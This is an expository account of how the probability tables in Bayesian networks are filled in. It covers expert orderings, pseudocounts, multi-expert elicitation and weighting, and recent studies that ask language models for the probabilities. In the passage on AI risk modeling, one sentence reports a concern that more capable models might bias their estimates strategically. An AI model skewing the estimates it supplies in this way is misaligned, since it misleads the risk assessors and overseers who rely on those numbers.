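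When the expert can rank every row from least to most probable, a program merges neighbouring rows until none is out of order. Usually some pairs have no order, such as the row with only a tumour and the row with only raised calcium. The number of sets of rows the program must then compare grows from 7,580 for five parents to nearly 8 million for six and 2.4 trillion for seven. *A new parameter Learning Method for Bayesian Networks with Qualitative Influences* (2012) avoids these comparisons by repeating the merging for one linear order after another, with about the same accuracy.

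Orderings also limit the probabilities in rows with no patients. If such a row's probability cannot exceed that of a row in which 4 of 10 patients have the symptom, it can be anything from 0 to 0.4. *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences* (Feelders and van der Gaag, 2012) adds statements that a parent makes no difference in some context. In the HIV network, for example, condom use makes no difference for people who do not have intercourse. The builder can then pool the cases from the two rows that differ only in that parent, so 6 of 18 and 4 of 5 become 10 of 23.

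The tie at 0.875 is a little odd, since it means that a tumour does not change the probability for a patient with raised calcium. If the expert adds that the probability must be at least ten percentage points higher with a tumour, the estimates become 0.914 with a tumour and 0.814 without. This again requires a number from the expert, so Feelders and van der Gaag would ask for one only where pooling has produced an implausible tie.

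An expert's ordering of probabilities can be combined with their numerical estimates. Suppose an expert estimates a probability as 0.4 in one row, with a weight of ten cases, and 0.2 in a second row, with a weight of five, and says that the second cannot be higher than the first. The records show 4 of 20 in the first row and 3 of 5 in the second. Adding the expert's imaginary cases gives 8 of 30 (0.27) and 4 of 10 (0.4), which violates the ordering, so the rows are pooled and both get 12/40, or 0.3.

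### A gain worth two patients

To see how much the signs help, Feelders and van der Gaag needed a network whose true probabilities they knew. They took a simplified version of the oesophagus network, with 40 two-valued variables and 95 probabilities, drew artificial patients from it, and tried to recover the tables from those patients. They measured the error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ Pr(x) · log (Pr(x) / Pr′(x)), summed over all combinations of values x

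where Pr is the true distribution and Pr′ the estimated one. It is 0 when the two agree, and infinite if the estimate rules out something that can happen.

| Artificial patients | Error without signs | Error with signs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.525 | 0.504 |
| 100 | 0.291 | 0.277 |
| 500 | 0.067 | 0.064 |
| 1,500 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

The signs reduced the error at every sample size, but by only 3% to 5%, whereas going from 50 to 100 patients cut it by 45%. If the error falls smoothly over that range, all the signs in the network were worth about two or three extra patients. They were also bound to be right, because Feelders and van der Gaag read them off the network's own probabilities. The better argument for the method, from the coma example, is that the finished network does not reason in ways its users would reject on sight. On real data, *A new parameter Learning Method* found an improvement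 too small to be statistically significant.

Zhou and colleagues compared orderings with pseudocounts on twelve published networks, again with artificial cases. In this experiment, "pseudocounts" means one imaginary case per value. These are the average errors with 100 cases:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Counting alone | 1.59 |
| Orderings, no pseudocounts | 1.22 |
| Pseudocounts, no orderings | 0.42 |
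| Both | 0.36 |
| Both, with one sign wrong | 0.43 |

They averaged the error over the rows with equal weight, so these figures are not comparable with the previous ones. Most of the improvement came from the pseudocounts, which need no input from experts. They help in the many rows with few cases or none, where counting gives zeros. Adding orderings reduced the error by another 0.06 on average, but orderings were not available everywhere. In Alarm, the anaesthesia network, only 20 of the 46 arrows had a sign.

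### When the ordering is wrong

A single wrong sign was enough to cancel the average gain. The harm was mainly in small networks, where one sign is a large share of the knowledge. In Earthquake, which has five variables and four signs, the error was 0.14 with pseudocounts alone, 0.11 with the correct signs added and 0.46 with one of them reversed. Alarm was much less affected, and its signs still helped when five of the twenty were wrong.

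Altendorf's group at Oregon State University encountered a real error rather than an artificial one. For *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012, first presented in 2005), Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich built networks for five public data sets from common knowledge and earlier publications, without looking at the data. They learned the tables from samples of 1 to 50 cases, fifty times for each sample size, and tested the networks on a third of the data, which they had set aside. On four of the data sets, networks with signs generally did as well as or better than the same networks without them, and the gain was clearest with very small samples.

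The fifth set records whether 306 patients survived after breast cancer surgery. Altendorf and colleagues made the plausible assumptions that survival falls with age and with the number of affected lymph nodes, and rises with the year of the operation. In the data, however, old patients had a high chance of survival as well as young ones, and none of the three variables alone gave any information about survival. Always predicting the most common outcome worked better than either network for every sample size up to 50 cases. The graph was partly responsible, since the network without signs also did worse.

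A wrong ordering is worse than a wrong number because more data doesn't correct it. Suppose an expert insists that a treatment raises the chance of recovery, when it actually lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4. With 1,000 patients in each row, pooling puts both estimates at 0.5, and a million patients in each row would give the same result. If the expert had instead estimated 0.9 for the treated patients, with a weight of ten cases, 1,000 patients would have brought the estimate down to 0.405.

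The builder should therefore check how badly the data contradict an ordering before pooling. In the coma example, 14 of the 16 patients with raised calcium fell into a coma, and two of the 16 had tumours. If tumours made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of the two tumour patients did not fall into a coma, so the clash is no reason to doubt the expert. But a clash between 600 of 1,000 and 400 of 1,000 is too large to be chance, and the builder should go back and ask the expert.

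### Several experts and one table

So far there has been one expert. The two oncologists in Amsterdam gave a single answer that they had agreed on. Several protocols try to keep the benefit of such discussion without hiding the experts' first disagreements. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021), in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, used one called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

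1. The facilitator recruits a varied group of experts.
2. The experts clarify what the questions mean, and each privately gives a best estimate with a lowest and a highest plausible value.
3. Everyone sees all the answers, without names.
4. The group discusses the differences, the reasons and the evidence, and sorts out questions that people had read in different ways.
5. Each expert privately gives a second, final answer.
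6. The facilitator combines the final answers by a formula.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, starts much like IDEA. The facilitator trains the experts and gives them a summary of the evidence, and each expert writes down a range, a median and quartiles alone. The facilitator then fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group for discussion. The group agrees on one distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after hearing the whole discussion, and checks what it implies before accepting it. There is a risk that a forceful expert will sway the group. IDEA instead averages the experts' final answers without changing them.

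Either way, each number takes a lot of work. Barons and colleagues used IDEA with five experts on household food security in the Australian state of Victoria. The table had two two-valued parents, one three-valued parent and four grades of food security, so it had 12 rows and 48 entries. Each expert gave an estimate with lower and upper bounds for every entry, 144 numbers in all, and answered 20 test questions. This took two days, whereas the oncologists had supplied 900 numbers in ten hours. A second study, on bees and other pollinators, took two days to get 16 probabilities with their bounds, even though its designers had already cut the table down so that the experts could finish. Time spent on bounds, second rounds and test questions leaves less time for tables with more parents, which is the trade-off that the title of Barons and colleagues' paper refers to. In 2025 Blomaard and colleagues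 still called such protocols burdensome for full tables.

Experts do not always agree after discussion. In one row of the food table, they put the share of households with very low food security at 8%, 10%, 6%, 5% and 60%. The plain average is 18%, a figure none of them gave. The study's equal-weight combination is 10%, much nearer the median of 8%. The fifth expert may have misread the question or may have been the only one who understood poverty in that group, and a formula cannot determine which.

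### Weighting experts by a test

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed settling such cases by testing the experts on questions from their own field whose answers the facilitator already knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the true answer should fall below with probability 5%, 50% and 95%. If the expert is well calibrated, then over twenty questions the true answer should fall below the lowest value about once, between the lowest and middle values about nine times, between the middle and highest about nine times, and above the highest about once.

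Suppose expert A's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, and expert B's are 4, 6, 6 and 4. B's 90% ranges missed the truth eight times out of twenty, when they should have missed about twice. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which is 0.97 for A and 0.006 for B. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't get a high weight by answering "between 0 and 100%" every time. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a threshold. Unless B's ranges are much more informative, A's weight is more than a hundred times B's.

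This deals well with gross overconfidence, but the weights are much less meaningful among good experts. A perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, because the score is the probability of doing worse by luck. The scores of two such experts will differ by a factor of two or more about half the time, and by a factor of ten or more about one time in ten. The test questions also have to resemble the table, because an expert may know a field's published statistics perfectly and still judge a rare combination of parents poorly.

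Cooke and other researchers have compared the two kinds of average on test questions from dozens of past studies. Performance weights usually did better, though by less on questions not used to set the weights. Barons and colleagues add little evidence for either kind. In the bee study, the scores gave no reason to weight the ten experts differently. In the food study, InterBeta reproduced the equal-weight and performance-weight tables equally well, and Barons and colleagues suggest that builders who interpolate might skip the test questions to save time. But this experiment measured how smooth the two tables were, and there was no true table to compare them with, so it cannot show which set of weights was more accurate.

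### Averaging tables or averaging networks

Even with equal weights, the word "average" hides a choice. Take two experts who have agreed on an arrow from a disease to a symptom but not on the numbers:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the tables | Average of the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Symptom, given the disease | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Symptom, given no disease | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
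| Disease, given the symptom | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The third column averages the two experts' entries. The fourth averages their probabilities for each full combination. For disease with symptom, these are 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 for the first expert and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 for the second. Their mean is 0.059, and dividing by 0.11, the mean probability of the disease, gives 0.54 for the symptom given the disease. The second expert thinks the disease is ten times as common, so that expert's 0.50 gets ten times the weight of the first expert's 0.90.

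Averaging networks can change the graph. Suppose both experts say that two causes are independent, but one thinks each has probability 0.1 and the other thinks each has probability 0.5. The average probability of having both is (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13, while the product of the averages is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The causes are therefore dependent in the averaged network, although neither expert believes that they are, and the builder would have to add an arrow. Averaging tables keeps the graph, which is enough reason for most builders to do it. A builder who wants the result of averaging networks can still get it without changing the graph, by running each expert's network separately and weighting its conclusion by the probability it gave to the patient's findings. Here the weights are 0.116 and 0.18, and the result is again 0.40.

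The order of the steps matters less when the builder interpolates. Barons and colleagues compared combining the experts' tables before interpolating with combining them afterwards, and found no clear difference.

Once the builder has a combined table, new records can correct it through pseudocounts, and the builder can make a first guess at the table's weight from how much the experts disagree. If their answers have mean m and variance v, the matching beta distribution is worth m(1 − m) / v − 1 cases. In the row of the food table where one expert said 60%, the five answers for high food security were 28%, 25%, 13%, 15% and 20%. Their mean is 0.20, and the formula gives them a weight of about 39 households. The answers for very low food security get a weight of fewer than two. The usual form of pseudocounts allows only one weight for a whole row, so the builder has to choose between these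 weights, and the smaller one is safer. Even 39 may be too generous, because experts who have read the same studies can agree closely and all be wrong.

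## 2024 to 2026: asking language models

Five experts needed two days to fill in the 48 entries of the food security table. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can produce 48 numbers in minutes. Its training text includes much of the literature that builders used to search by hand, but not the counts that the literature left out. By 2025 researchers had begun to measure how good these numbers are.

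### Eighty published networks

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test on whole probability tables in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They took eighty networks from bnRep, a public collection of more than 200 networks from academic papers, and kept the published graphs. They then asked eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to supply the tables.

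Nafar and colleagues asked for the probabilities in two ways. One prompt asked for a whole distribution at once, for example the probabilities of no pain, mild pain and severe pain given a disease. The other asked about each state separately, and a program divided the answers by their total. For example, answers of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 1.2, so they become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. Witteman and colleagues had advised interviewers to ask doctors for the whole distribution, but with language models the separate questions worked better in seven of eight cases. Nafar and colleagues suggest that when a model writes several numbers in a row, each depends on those before it, so an early number can distort the rest.

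They scored the tables by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure that Feelders and van der Gaag had used, with logarithms to base 2. A score of 0 means perfect agreement. Here are the scores of four possible answers when the published row is 0.9 and 0.1:

| Answer | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 2.19 |

The last answer would score infinity, but Nafar and colleagues avoid that by adding 0.00000001 to every probability. The score penalizes overconfidence heavily, so an answer that puts 99.9% on the right value does no better than a uniform guess. The divergence of a whole network is the sum of the row scores, each multiplied by the probability of its parent configuration, so a bad answer hardly affects the total if only one patient in ten thousand falls into that row.

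With separate questions, seven of the eight models came closer to the published tables than a uniform guess did, and for six the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning did not help here, since R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than GPT-4o. When Nafar and colleagues swapped the variable names at random, so that a question might concern construction time given lung cancer, the answers were barely better than random numbers, so the models' advantage came from the content of the questions.

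A model also assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Nafar and colleagues asked only for the most likely state and used the probabilities of the possible replies as the probabilities of the states. These estimates did worse than random numbers. If a disease affects one patient in ten, "absent" is the right reply, and a model can give it a probability near 100% even though the disease is absent in only 90% of patients. States missing from the twenty most likely replies also got a probability of zero.

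In medicine, most models beat the uniform guess even without descriptions of the variables, but in social science and environmental science most did poorly. When every row had equal weight, most models' answers to whole-distribution questions became worse than a uniform guess, which matters to a builder whose network must handle unusual patients.

### Where the published tables came from

The papers behind bnRep are public, and Nafar and colleagues concede that the models may have seen them in training. A model that remembers a table would score well even if it could not fill in a new one. The good results in medicine without descriptions could come from memory of the networks or from general medical knowledge. Some of the descriptions, which GPT-4o wrote from the original papers, also reveal the direction of an effect. One variable, for example, is described as a lack of supervision "which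 may lead to the use of unqualified oil".

Even if a model had never seen the papers, its score would be hard to interpret because the networks' probabilities come from different kinds of sources. The collection labels each network by its source, which can be data, experts, established knowledge, a mixture, or numbers made up for a demonstration. Nafar and colleagues list the labels but do not count the networks under each one. Where experts supplied the probabilities, a low divergence means that the model agrees with those experts, including their mistakes. The experts in Fenton's telecoms project, for example, filled in a table by hand that contradicted their own beliefs, and a model would have scored worse against it for giving the right probabilities. Where someone made up the numbers, agreement means nothing. The benchmark is good evidence that language models have some information about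 the probabilities in such tables, but poor evidence of how far their numbers lie from real frequencies.

### Adding a few cases

Nafar and colleagues next treated the models' answers as an expert's opinion and added them to the data as pseudocounts. They drew artificial cases from each published network and compared three estimates: the counts alone, the counts with a uniform prior, and the counts with a prior from GPT-4o. The GPT-4o prior gave better estimates than the uniform prior at every sample size, most clearly between 3 and 30 cases. With three cases, it came closer to the published tables than the counts alone did with thirty. With 10,000 cases, the counts alone came closest.

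The small weight given to the prior explains much of this. The weight was one divided by the number of cases in the sample, so with thirty cases the model's probability counted as a thirtieth of a patient in each row. If a row has one patient, who has the symptom, and the model's probability is 0.2, the combined estimate is 0.97. If the row has no patients, the estimate is 0.2. At this weight the model does little except fill the empty rows, and a large sample leaves few of those, all for rare combinations of parent values. Counting alone also puts zeros in rows with few cases, which greatly increases the divergence, so the comparison with the uniform prior is fairer.

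A second experiment used real records from nine public data sets and asked the networks to classify cases. Its score was macro F1. For one class, say "sick", precision is the share of patients labelled sick who really are, and recall is the share of sick patients whom the program labels sick. F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the classes. If 70 of 100 patients are healthy and a program calls everybody healthy, it is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for the healthy and 0 for the sick, so its macro F1 is 0.41.

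The networks had either a graph that a program learned from the data or the simple one-disease graph of the 1960s programs, with an arrow from the class to every finding. These are the averages over the nine data sets with GPT-4o's numbers:

| Training cases | Learned graph, data alone | Learned graph, with the model | Simple graph, data alone | Simple graph, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
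| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Without any data, GPT-4o's numbers scored 0.57 and 0.61, against 0.50 for random guessing. They were weak alone but useful as a supplement, though the gain with all the training data was not statistically significant.

The rise from 0.63 to 0.70 was uneven across the nine data sets. Three accounted for almost all of it, with gains of 0.16 to 0.21 each. Three others did not change, and one fell from 0.97 to 0.91. On a data set of votes in the US Congress, GPT-4o's estimates alone scored 0.24 with the learned graph, far below random guessing, although combining them with ten cases still helped.

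The test also gave the method two advantages that a builder with only ten cases would not have. The graph was learned from the full training set, and Nafar and colleagues chose the weight of the prior (half, one or two times the number of training cases) by trying each value on training cases they had set aside.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six leading models for prior distributions over real quantities from several fields, and estimated that a model's prior was worth about five samples on average. On that estimate, if a model gives a symptom a probability of 0.2 and three of five patients have it, the combined probability is (1 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.4. A builder would want to give the model more weight for a well-studied disease than for a rare pump failure. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models about population statistics on personality, health and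 pay. Their 95% ranges missed the true value far too often, so a weight calculated from such a range would be too large. The paper tests a remedy, conformal prediction, which widens the ranges according to the models' errors on questions with known answers. Cooke's method uses similar questions to test human experts. The models did better than a flat guess of 50% on familiar topics but struggled with specialised health data, which is where a builder most needs help.

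Some systems use no data. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a system that builds a small network for a question and takes its conditional probabilities directly from a language model. It queries the model for the probability of the hypothesis given each factor, and assumes that the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. This assumption would be dangerous for a rare disease. Suppose the prevalence is 1% and each of two independent findings is nine times as common in people with the disease. The correct probability of disease given either finding alone is 8.3%. Multiplying the odds from the two findings as if the prior were even gives 0.8% instead of the correct 45%, because the low prevalence is counted twice.

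### A hundred personas from one model

Other researchers hoped to get more out of a model by having it play many different respondents. Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, describe a "virtual survey" for a network of eight variables about whether people in India would consult an Ayurvedic doctor, a practitioner of traditional medicine, for diabetes. They wrote the graph themselves from theories in health psychology. Its probability tables have 86 rows and need 99 probabilities in total.

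1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, writes 100 short profiles of imaginary customers, such as a 48-year-old housewife from Uttar Pradesh and a 32-year-old software engineer from Bengaluru.
2. For every row and every profile, a program sends the model the profile, the meaning of the variable and its values, and the relevant part of the graph, and asks for a distribution.
3. For each entry, the program drops the ten highest and ten lowest answers, averages the other eighty (a trimmed mean) and rescales the row so that it adds up to 1.
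4. It draws 100,000 artificial cases from the finished network and estimates all the tables again by counting them.

The survey took 8,601 calls to the model, about two hours and about six dollars. (The paper's introduction says that a two-valued variable with four three-valued parents needs 27 probabilities. It needs 3⁴ = 81.)

The last step can only add noise, although Rahul and Chowdhury say it refines the tables and smooths out sampling noise. The artificial cases contain only information already in the tables, so counting infinitely many of them would give back the same numbers. With 100,000 cases, an average row of the largest table receives about 1,850, and an entry of 0.30 has a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,850), or about 0.01. In a row with only ten cases, the same entry has an error of about 0.14. It is better to keep the trimmed means and skip the step.

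The trimmed mean is less useful than the word "survey" suggests. People in a real survey report their own intentions, which the researcher counts, whereas each persona here estimates a probability, and all the estimates come from one model. If Gemini overstates an entry by 15 points for every persona, the average of eighty answers will still be 15 points too high, even though it is very precise.

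Rahul and Chowdhury acknowledge that no one has compared these tables with the behaviour of real customers. They checked instead whether the network behaved as the psychological theories predict, and it did so for seven predictions out of eleven. But the graph came from the same theories, and Gemini's training data very probably included them. The practical advice is about Indian patients, but its only evidence is Gemini's numbers. In the network, customers who feel able to follow the treatment have a high intention of consulting the doctor with probability 0.84, against 0.53 for all customers, but artificially raising that confidence increases the probability only to 0.54. Campaigns to change both confidence and community norms did best.

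### Panels tested against known answers

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested a similar panel on measured quantities, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. Five personas give estimates with reasons, another copy of the model summarises them without names, and the personas revise their estimates, roughly as human experts do under the IDEA protocol. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's rate, showed the five personas the others, and asked them for the missing rate in a single round.

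GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the mean of the other agents was off by 12 to 20. The correlation between the models' estimates and the true rates was at least 0.91. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and tasks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three sets. A negative correlation is expected from a panel that has only the other agents' rates, because their mean is slightly lower when the hidden rate is high. Most of the gain came from the agents' names, so the models were drawing on what they knew about each agent's strength.

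These models are newer than Nafar's, and real frequencies are a better test than published tables. But the task is easier than filling an empty table, because the panel sees many neighbouring answers, like a builder who has reliable figures for most rows and lacks a few. The panel's uncertainty estimates were again unreliable, since its plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. *PromptNCE* (2026) reports much weaker results without neighbouring answers. Asked directly for conditional probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4 correlated with the frequencies of human answers at 0.72 on one data set but only 0.35 and 0.23 on two others, and GPT-5.2 did worse. A prompt that compared an answer with alternatives raised these correlations to 0.80, 0.45 and 0.27.

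Lorenz and Fritz also used artificial panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on melting ice sheets. The artificial panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities, and the gaps were widest where every panel was least certain. In a study of ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz traced a systematic gap to a question that left unclear what the probability was conditional on, and the estimates became consistent when the question was clearer. The oncologists in Amsterdam had the same difficulty when they lost track of which event was the condition.

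Even when panels agree with each other, a persona may not be able to stand in for a particular expert. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), several models answered a security survey in the roles of six human experts. The models rarely agreed with one another, their similarity to the human answers was mostly zero, and the same model's answers changed between runs. The six humans also disagreed widely, so there was no single expert opinion to match.

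*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where the participants wanted simulated experts tested for modeling the risks of AI, because people who know both AI and, say, biological weapons are scarce and expensive. Some participants objected that the method is new and lacks empirical support. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose danger is in question, and that more capable models might bias the estimates strategically. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even where a model forecasts as well. Jackson and colleagues recommend structured procedures, validation and human oversight rather than a ban.

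### Whether the numbers fit together

A network multiplies its entries, so the probabilities a language model gives should at least be consistent with one another and with the model's decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested consistency with decisions on four diagnostic tasks, two of them based on belief networks that a paediatric expert had built. In separate conversations, they asked each model for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

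A model's decision about whether to diagnose a patient can contain information that its stated probability leaves out. For example, among patients to whom a model gives a 30% probability of disease, half of those it diagnoses might be ill, but only a fifth of the others. Yamin and colleagues found that decisions added information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though only a little for the better models. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A builder who doubts a stated probability can therefore ask for decisions too, as the analysts of the 1970s asked for bets.

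They also checked the rule of averages that Celeux and colleagues had used to catch experts' mistakes, averaging over some further fact about the patient. The models broke the rule by more than a standard statistical program did on the same data, and the models whose decisions best fitted their probabilities were not the ones that followed the rule most closely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for the same faults by constructing a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone holding the stated probabilities would accept and that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite would pay £60 for a bet that returns £100 if the event happens and £50 for a bet that returns £100 if it doesn't, losing £10 either way.

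The order of the questions also matters. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman in a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. In each session they asked who was probably the doctor, and asked again after revealing that one of the two had performed surgery. They also asked what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. The revised answers came close to what Bayes's rule gives from the models' other answers, but in 99% to 100% of the sessions the models put the share of nurses at exactly 0%. In a network, that zero would make a single report of surgery, however unreliable, enough to conclude with certainty that the person was the doctor. Claude's revised answer was 100% in all 210 sessions where the questions about shares came first, and had a median of 95% where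 they came last. People's answers also shifted with the order, though less.

Newer models are more consistent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven of them 1,590 prompts containing records and checked the same rule of averages. The most consistent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed it by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds. An error of 0.12 turns 50% into 53%, and is about a quarter of the size at which random errors began to harm the diagnoses of Hepar II. Longer reasoning again made no difference. The most consistent models used 400 to 500 words or word fragments of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. Potash rightly scores accuracy separately, because a table copied from an unusual hospital can obey every rule of probability and still be wrong for the next patient. The prompts also contained the records needed to infer the answer,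 whereas a network builder turns to a language model when there are no records.
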